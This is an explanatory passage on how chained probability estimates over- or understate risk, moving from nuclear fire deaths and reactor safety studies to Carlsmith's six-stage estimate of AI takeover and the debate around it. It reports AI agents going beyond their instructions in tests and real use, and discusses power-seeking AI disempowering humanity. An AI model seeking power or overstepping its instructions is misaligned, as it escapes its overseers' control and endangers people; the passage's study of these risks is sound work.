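Bean looked only for errors that exaggerate the soot, but chained models can also understate a danger, even when every value in them is reasonable or cautious. The analyst may leave out a route to harm, treat safeguards that fail together as if they failed independently, or rely on a wrong argument. Multiplying medians, as described earlier, also lowers the estimate of expected harm, but readers can see the medians and question them, which is harder to do with a route that was left out.

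### Fire left out of the death toll

In the 1980s, American officials estimated the deaths from a nuclear attack without a separate allowance for fire. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, calls their method blast scaling. It assumes that a given blast pressure kills the same share of people as it did at Hiroshima, where about 30% of people died at 1.5 kilometres from the centre, where the pressure reached 5 pounds per square inch. A one-megaton bomb produces that pressure 6.5 kilometres out, so the method assumes that about 30% would die there.

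The Hiroshima death rates already include people who burned. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) reports that postwar investigators attributed most of the casualties to burns. The method goes wrong because the reach of heat grows faster with yield than the reach of blast. At Hiroshima, places that experienced 5 pounds per square inch of blast pressure received 12 to 13 calories of heat per square centimetre. Places at the same pressure from a one-megaton bomb would receive about 45, enough to ignite almost any household material facing the fireball.

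Postol compared three rules for an attack with 100 one-megaton bombs, one over the centre of each of the 100 largest American cities.

| Rule | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Blast scaling | 14–15 million | 22–23 million |
| Fire also kills the people whom blast injured | 27–33 million | not given |
| Fire kills everyone within 9.5–13 km | 36–56 million | 3–11 million |

Adding fire to the model raises the death toll by a factor of 2 to 4 but reduces the number of injured, because many people counted as injured under blast scaling would die in the fires. A hospital planner who used blast scaling would therefore prepare for too many patients, even though the method underestimates deaths.

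The top of Postol's range is a high estimate because he assumes that nobody inside the fire survives, although many people escaped the Tokyo fire of 1945. He also describes the fire's radius as highly uncertain. But his main finding doesn't depend on the largest radius. The National Research Council's rule for burned area, which the Council considered low, gives a radius of about 8.9 kilometres for a one-megaton bomb. If everyone within that distance died, the toll would still be about twice the blast-scaling figure.

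The finding is less secure for smaller weapons. In an attack on 101 military and industrial sites, Postol's fire rule gives 25 to 37 million deaths with one-megaton bombs but about 8 million with 100-kiloton ones. The smaller fires would have a radius of about 4.5 kilometres, and he thinks many people who were not badly hurt would have some chance of escaping.

Frankel and colleagues explain that American planners never included fire when they calculated the damage a weapon would do to its target, because fire is hard to quantify. Blast depends less on the details of the target, so it attracted most of the research money. Leaving out fire is cautious for a planner who wants to be sure of destroying a target, because fire can only add to the damage. But it makes an estimate of civilian deaths too low.

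### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. Their trees had four to eight branches and covered the reasons a car might not start. They varied which causes the tree left out, how much detail it gave, and whether a cause appeared as one branch or two.

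When a fault tree leaves out some causes of a car's failure, people who see it should assign more probability to causes it doesn't name. If four causes each account for a quarter of all failures and the tree shows only two, they should put half the probability on "something else". *Fault Trees* found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. More detail made little difference, but splitting a cause into two branches made people think it was more important, although nothing about the car had changed.

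The experiments tested how people divide up the causes of a failure, not how they estimate its overall probability, so they don't show how far too low an incomplete risk estimate would be. They do suggest that a reviewer who works through the listed branches may feel the list is complete when it isn't. How an analyst divides up an event can also change the estimate, which matters for the dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy.

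Planners knew that cities burn, but other routes to harm are missing from a chain because nobody has discovered them yet. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Street lights went out in Honolulu, about 1,500 kilometres away, and over the following months satellites failed as they passed through electrons that the explosion had left in orbit. Frankel and colleagues list both effects among the major surprises of the test programme, so a careful analyst in 1961 would probably have left them out.

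### Safeguards that fail together

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Norman Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. When an accident required several safeguards to fail, the team multiplied their failure probabilities. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5.

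Multiplying assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a single event can disable several at once. The team knew this and tried to allow for these common causes. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the team had handled them poorly.

The main example Rasmussen's team used was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together about one time in a trillion. The team also considered the possibility that in 1% of the cases where one rod failed, a shared cause made the other two fail as well. All three would then fail together about one time in a million, which is a million times as often as if they failed independently.

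The team treated these two figures as the ends of a range and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", since the lower figure was absurd and nothing justified giving it equal weight.

The study's wider result was less affected than this example suggests. Regulators later found that the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany had been inoperable when tested. That was one case in 659 reactor-years. If such a fault lasted two weeks before a monthly test revealed it, the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. Because this figure is based on only one failure, the true ratio could easily be much higher or lower.

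In March 1975, a shared cause, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, disabled several systems that were supposed to back each other up. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, leaving only a small pump meant for another purpose to supply water. The operators repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

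Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire had a one in 300 chance of melting the core. The team assumed that the last four valves could fail at random at any time, after an average of five and a half hours. But all four ran on compressed air from the same tank, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and concluding that it has a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

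### What happened to the core-melt estimate

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. But they were sure that its error bounds, a factor of 5, were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data and poor statistics, as well as the treatment of common causes. They also noted that the study's team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the bounds.

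Error bounds that are too narrow can lead readers to underestimate the expected risk. The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, and some readers mistook them for means. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is 5 times its median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If it is really 20 times the median, the mean is about 5 times the median. A reader who accepts the study's median but thinks its error bounds are too narrow should therefore expect more accidents than the study implied.

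When Lewis and colleagues wrote, no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt in several hundred reactor-years, but some of the group admitted "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Six months later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators. The Reactor Safety Study had listed both as important contributors to risk. The accident was therefore poor evidence that the study's team had overlooked a way for a serious accident to happen, but it suggested that their estimated frequency might be too low.

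The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the 1975 estimate. But one tsunami knocked out the emergency power for all three Fukushima reactors, so treating their meltdowns as independent would repeat the mistake in the control-rod calculation. Counting accidents instead of cores gives about one per 7,000 reactor-years, three times the estimate.

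This comparison is rough. The study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Newer plants and better training have also changed the risk since 1975, and three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The record suggests the original estimate was somewhat low, but doesn't support the idea that neglecting common causes made it hundreds of times too low.

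### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a complete model with realistic dependence gives the right probability only if its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem with a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all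 of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. The table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
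| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |

If an argument for safety is flawed, the reader is left with roughly the probability of catastrophe they would have assigned without it, since the flaw is not itself evidence of danger. If there is no plausible way for the catastrophe to happen, that probability may be tiny, and the correction for a possible flaw will be small. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

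Error rates in science and medicine offer clues to how often arguments fail. One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers would still never be retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These figures come from very different work, so they show only that a one in 1,000 chance of error is plausible.

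Expert teams make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15. The designers understood the physics well enough, but their model left out an important reaction involving one type of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

Longer chains have more places for such mistakes. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated that the chance of it creating matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. That is more than a million times the 2 in a billion figure.

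Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The case had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. In this case, correcting the flaw lowered the upper limit on the risk even further, to less than one in a trillion per year.

Doubt about an argument could just as well lower a moderate probability as raise it. But when a report gives one in a billion, doubt should raise the estimate, because almost any other plausible figure is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate that a catastrophe is nearly certain. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one in a billion figure would still rise to about one in 10 million.

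The formula matters more for a claim that a war would cause no global cooling than for nuclear winter estimates of around 2% per century, which a small chance of error would barely change. For example, rerunning the Los Alamos simulation with slightly different winds or fuel would not remove the doubt about its missing moisture.

Cautious inputs don't protect against errors in the model itself. An engineer can set every value at its 95th percentile and still miss a reaction the model leaves out. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, provided they don't share a mistaken theory or a faulty measurement.

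### Finding the net direction

A single study can overestimate risk at some links and underestimate it at others. Rasmussen's team handled common causes poorly, which tended to make accidents look too unlikely. The team also used many cautious assumptions borrowed from regulators and gave operators little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. Both choices made accidents look too likely. Lewis and colleagues found no way to weigh these errors against each other. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

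*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. It agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13. Dividing the 1975 estimate by 12 gives a rate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce fewer than 0.2 core melts. The firm's central estimate therefore looks much too optimistic, even allowing for differences in reactor design, but its worst case fits the record fairly well.

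Whether a chained estimate is too high or too low depends on the size of its errors as well as their number. If three inputs are each twice as high as they should be and a fourth is ten times too low, the product is 20% too low. Omitting a route to harm also lowers the estimate, because each route adds to the total instead of multiplying it. Suppose a model predicts 10 deaths from a route that would cause 1, and omits another route that would cause 20. The true total is 21, so the model predicts less than half the deaths despite exaggerating the first route tenfold.

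The famine estimate of more than 5 billion deaths is fairly clearly too high. Even with the most soot in the corrected range, the harms that the famine model leaves out would have to kill about 4.7 billion more people for the toll to reach that estimate. It is much less clear whether the estimate for the 5 Tg war is too high or too low, because continued trade would lower the toll and the omitted harms would raise it.

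## Multiplying stage probabilities for AI takeover

One way to estimate the likelihood of an AI takeover, in which humanity permanently loses control to AI systems, is to break it into stages and multiply their probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written by a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It multiplied six probabilities and estimated about a 5% chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go.

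### Carlsmith's six stages

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. Such a system might seek power that nobody meant it to have, because power helps with many objectives. Here, a system is aligned if it would not seek such power in any situation it actually encounters.

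| Stage | What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
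| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his timelines figure on his own forecast and his colleagues' research, and encouraged readers to substitute their own. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks without planning anything. He gave alignment difficulty only 40% because the premise requires aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. He expected full alignment to be very hard, but he also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them.

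He gave high-impact failures a 35% chance of not happening, mostly because he expected smaller accidents, often called warning shots, to come first and prompt a response. He gave disempowerment 40% because $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a long way from the loss of all human power.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh would be enough to double the product.

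### Ten points at every stage

Subtracting ten percentage points from every stage gives 1.6%. Adding ten points, with the last stage capped at 100%, gives 13%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, yet few people could defend a choice between 55% and 65% for any one stage.

Adding ten percentage points to a stage's probability increases the product more when that probability is low. Raising the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising the probability of incentives from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

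Carlsmith got a wider range, about 1% to 40%, by multiplying all his low-end values together and then all his high-end values. This stacks the extremes, and he found that drawing values at random narrowed the range. He noted that the random draws missed some of the correlation between stages, so the narrower range may be too narrow. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

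### Silver's estimate for Trump

Critics often say such estimates involve the multiple-stage fallacy. The alleged error is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability that seems reasonable, and multiply them to reach a number that is much too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name after first calling it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

The main example in Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages, from the early "free-for-all" among the candidates to the "endgame", and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

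By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, which he later won. Silver's numbers implied at most 25%, since two stages remained.

The example is weaker evidence against the original 2% estimate than it looks. *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance, and places the likely error in the last two stages. With a combined probability of 75% for those two stages and 50% for each of the first four, the estimate would have been 4.7%. This correction roughly triples the estimate but still leaves Trump a long shot. An event with a 2% chance also happens one time in 50, so a single nomination cannot settle whether the estimate was wrong.

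The criticism combines three possible mistakes: failing to update on the earlier stages, avoiding high probabilities, and ignoring other routes to the outcome. The mistakes differ in size and need different corrections.

### Updating on earlier stages

Each probability has to assume the earlier stages, and the difficulty is in imagining how much one would have learned by then.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safe one. An analyst who considers any stage on its own will estimate its probability at 60%. But each stage that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous, so the analyst should give each successive stage a higher probability, given that the earlier ones happened.

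| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without updating | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 4.7% |
| With updating | 60% | 75% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 27% |

The analyst who doesn't update gets an answer almost six times too low, even though 60% is a fair estimate for each stage on its own. Ignoring correlation lowers soot estimates in the same way.

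Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that the future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages that someone named in advance do happen, the reasoning behind them was probably right about the remaining stages too.

Carlsmith agreed with the principle and said he was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, since in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage, control may often be lost altogether. He prefers to find the common cause and make it a separate stage. In Silver's case, that could have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested very fast progress and a general inability of governments and companies to respond well. But he doubted that all the stages are correlated. For example,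 the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when the systems arrive.

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the other stages high probabilities too. Their answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of stages. This is weak evidence because there were only about a dozen reviewers. The correlations also describe how people's opinions vary, which may differ from how the stages depend on one another in the world.

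### Avoiding high probabilities

Assigning about 50% to every stage of a chain amounts to a strong claim that the final outcome is unlikely, even though many people feel that 50% is modest and 95% is overconfident. Soares observed that an analyst who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares feared that it reflected the method more than the evidence.

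Carlsmith anticipated this and included a version with three stages: the systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than misalignment (35%), and the result is catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had already thought it through in six stages and deliberately kept the versions consistent. He said that it did little to remove the possible bias.

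He also restated the argument in terms of survival, to counter the feeling that low probabilities are the sceptical and therefore respectable choice. In that version, humanity avoids catastrophe if any one stage fails to happen, and the probability of this is about 95%. Soares replied that restating the argument this way cannot reveal the problem. The new figure is the original result subtracted from 100%, so a bias that lowers the chance of catastrophe raises the chance of survival by the same amount.

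Soares's figures for the three stages were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly chose numbers for the six-stage version, he got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that the fallacy affected him too. Even so, someone willing to say 95% can get a high number from a six-stage chain.

The difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes mostly from beliefs about AI. Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for timelines, 2.7 times for alignment and almost 5 times for catastrophe, which together produce a 17-fold gap. Soares expected developers to use plainly unsafe-looking systems because competitors would do so anyway. He also expected society to fail to learn from any warning shot, as he thought it had failed to learn from Covid-19 about dangerous virus research. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but noted that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which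 were much smaller disasters, produced a strong reaction against nuclear power.

### Routes outside the chain

Multiplying the six stage probabilities gives the probability that all six stages happen, but a catastrophe could occur without all of them. For example, a company might release a misaligned system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore described his estimate as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

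Omitted pathways can badly distort an accident model, but they seem less serious here because the stages are broad. Almost any AI takeover scenario includes the systems being built, great damage and a loss of human power. Carlsmith doubted that routes outside his chain made up half of total risk. If they did, including them would only double his 5%. Failing to update made a nearly sixfold difference in the example above, so it is probably the larger problem.

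### The case for splitting an event into stages

Some outcomes do require many conditions to hold. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The fact that a tiny probability for this came from multiplying is no reason to reject it. He argued that people who estimate a risk directly, or in few stages, can overlook how many separate conditions it depends on.

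Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky had warned that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before building his model he had set the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks that writing out the steps helps people who have little else to go on, and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

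Kaufman's defence shows that an analyst can build a long chain in good faith. His probabilities could still be wrong, because an honest analyst can also forget to update on the earlier stages. A better test of a chain is whether every stage is required and each probability assumes the earlier stages have happened.

Analysts can also divide the same argument into different stages. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's stages onto a different set of claims. One of them is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding that claim as a seventh stage would lower the product unless its probability were 100%. If the other six probabilities already reflected it, the new product would be too low.

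### Multiplying towards doom

The same arithmetic can make catastrophe look likely. Soares offered a chain in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares said the numbers weren't his own. He wanted people who get a low risk by multiplying probabilities to reconcile their estimate with a chain like this.

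Carlsmith replied that the argument rests on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, which is far from certain. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, for instance. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival is 61%, not 22.5%. If the chance otherwise is 20%, the total is 38%. Leaving out alternative routes lowers the estimated chance of survival here, just as it lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain.

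An analyst can also inflate a risk by combining alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* calls this the reverse of Yudkowsky's charge. Suppose someone lists six independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance when the true figure is 5%. They would estimate a 47% chance that at least one happens, while the correct answer is 26%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, raised a different objection to the framing. He thought the chain leads readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody will deploy such a system, as a board-game player thinks about positions from which a win is nearly assured. The two questions can feel very different when there are many developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance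 of deploying a system that took over, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters and that his report could have emphasised it more. But he thought focusing on good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland's probabilities multiply to 30%.

### Where the forecasters part ways

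In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's stages. Carlsmith published the estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Stage | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
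| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three stages. Their figures imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 14%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after that. He put the chance that such damage would lead to an existential catastrophe at 38%, while their figures imply 2%.

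Part of that gap is about values, because whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends on how good one thinks it would be. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to forecasters on this ethical question. Without the last stage, the two estimates of the probability of disempowerment are 5.4% and 0.5%.

The superforecasters directly estimated the probability of the whole chain at 1%, five times the product of their stage estimates. This is some of the best evidence that multiplying lowers estimates, since the same group supplied both numbers, but it doesn't show which number is more accurate. The product also combines the median answer at each stage, and there may be no single forecaster who believed that combination. Forecasters who dislike very small numbers might also say 1% when they mean less.

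Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Replacing probabilities with distributions

*Dissolving AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) applied the method of the Drake equation study to Carlsmith's chain, drawing each stage's values from different people's estimates. Most of the draws were low, and the headline estimate was about 1.6%.

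Like Grilo's soot figure, this was a kind of geometric mean. But for a single future event, the probability to act on is the ordinary average. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% chance of landing heads should bet as if the chance were 50%, although the geometric mean is about 10%.

In the earlier example with six stages, suppose each stage's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, but now independently of the others. The median product is 2%, while the average is 4.7%, the same as multiplying six 60% figures. As with the Drake equation, using distributions instead of single estimates leaves the average unchanged. If the stages' probabilities move together, the average rises to 27%.

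Distributions are still useful for planning. In the independent case, about one-ninth of the draws account for more than half of the total risk. Research that showed whether the world resembles those draws would be very valuable.

The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The choice of average matters for these estimates too, since their median was about 3% and their mean about 17%. The reviewers were not a random sample of experts, so neither figure is a consensus.

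### Ten stages to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer chain for an earlier question, whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker | 16% |
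| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

Removing all five kinds of derailment would shorten the list but raise the product only to 1.1%. Most of the reduction comes from the technical and industrial stages, especially running costs. These stages are also the most likely to depend on each other. Very good algorithms could reduce running costs and help engineers design robots and chip factories, so success at the first stage should raise several later probabilities.

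Some of the stages are also required only by the definition of transformative AI. An AI could transform office work and research without robots and still not meet that definition. A reader can therefore accept the figure of under 1% and still expect enormous changes by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain is useful in one way for testing more confident forecasts. For ten stages to give even a 10% chance, their probabilities must have a geometric mean of 79%. Anyone more confident than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders has to explain which stages deserve probabilities that high, or why they aren't required.

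### What has changed since 2021

Progress since 2021 has mostly affected Carlsmith's first two stages. Developers now sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete to make them more capable. His estimates of 65% for timelines and 80% for incentives therefore look low. The incentives estimate should still be below 100%, because it concerns systems with all three of his properties, and some other design might be more useful by the time such systems are feasible.

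More certainty about these two stages would do little to settle the disagreement. Setting both to 100% raises Carlsmith's product to about 10% and the superforecasters' to 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar when it brought together people worried about AI risk and sceptics. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups did not seem to disagree strongly about near-term economic effects or progress in many AI capabilities. The worried group's most important uncertainties concerned alignment research, while the sceptics would learn more from demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and the development of lethal technologies.

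The evidence on the later stages is harder to interpret. AI agents have gone beyond their instructions in tests and in real use, which makes high-impact failures more plausible, but the losses have been far below $1 trillion. Such incidents are also the warning shots that Carlsmith hoped would prompt a response. An incident could therefore raise the probability of misbehaviour and lower the probability that it grows into a disaster, depending on how developers and governments respond.

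Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the middle of the chain. He accepts that power would help AI systems achieve many goals, but denies that they would therefore pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. To support the chain, someone must show that AI systems will care so little about people that they would accept a catastrophe to gain power.

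Thorstad also argues that the usual examples of misalignment involve simple systems, such as one trained to water tomatoes that learned to put a bucket over its head so it wouldn't see any dry ones. Modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

The GPT-4o example is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system can explain why an action is wrong and still take it in pursuit of a goal. His broader point is stronger, because the usefulness of power alone doesn't show how far a system would go to get it. That is a reason to doubt the case for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but it doesn't establish that either is very improbable.

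In his earlier review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad assigned a probability of 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Together, these two figures lower the final probability by a factor of 200,000, and his total of 0.00002% was the lowest of the twelve. That total depends on extreme confidence at both stages. By the reasoning about flawed arguments in the previous section, even a small chance that this confidence is misplaced would account for most of the total.

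### Comparing the AI and nuclear chains

The lessons about compounding and dependence carry over from nuclear winter, and so does the need for every link to describe the same world.

An analyst can overestimate or underestimate fuel per square metre by a factor of ten, but a stage probability can't exceed 1. A stage that Carlsmith put at 95% can be at most about 5% too low, and his product would rise only 20-fold even if all six stages were certain. There is no limit on the factor by which his product could be too high, since any stage could be close to zero. The lognormal formulas used for soot therefore don't apply to stage probabilities, particularly those close to 1.

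The larger difference is that researchers can measure fuel loads and soot yields, and a better figure for either would narrow the estimate for every war, while nobody can repeat the development of advanced AI and count how often humanity loses control. Some stages will still become clearer. People will find out whether the systems are feasible, and experiments can test how hard particular kinds of misalignment are to detect or remove. But the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the loss of all human power will probably remain a matter of judgement, and Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on that stage.

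## Chained estimates of harm from AI misuse

Estimates of the harm people might do with AI multiply quantities as well as probabilities, whereas estimates of AI takeover multiply only probabilities. A typical misuse model multiplies the number of people or groups who might attempt some kind of attack by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The analyst runs the chain once for a world without useful AI and again with AI helping the attackers, and the increase is called uplift.

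If AI doubled all four inputs, expected harm would rise 16-fold. Expressing uplift as the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it cancels errors that scale both estimates equally. An analyst who puts the number of attackers ten times too high in both estimates still gets the right ratio. Errors in how much AI changes each input don't cancel, and they compound.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, built for SaferAI, a research organisation. They cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The chance that an attack succeeds is itself modelled as a chain of up to 14 steps, all of which must succeed. The team tied its estimates to AI scores on two tests of hacking skill to see how the risk changes as AI improves.

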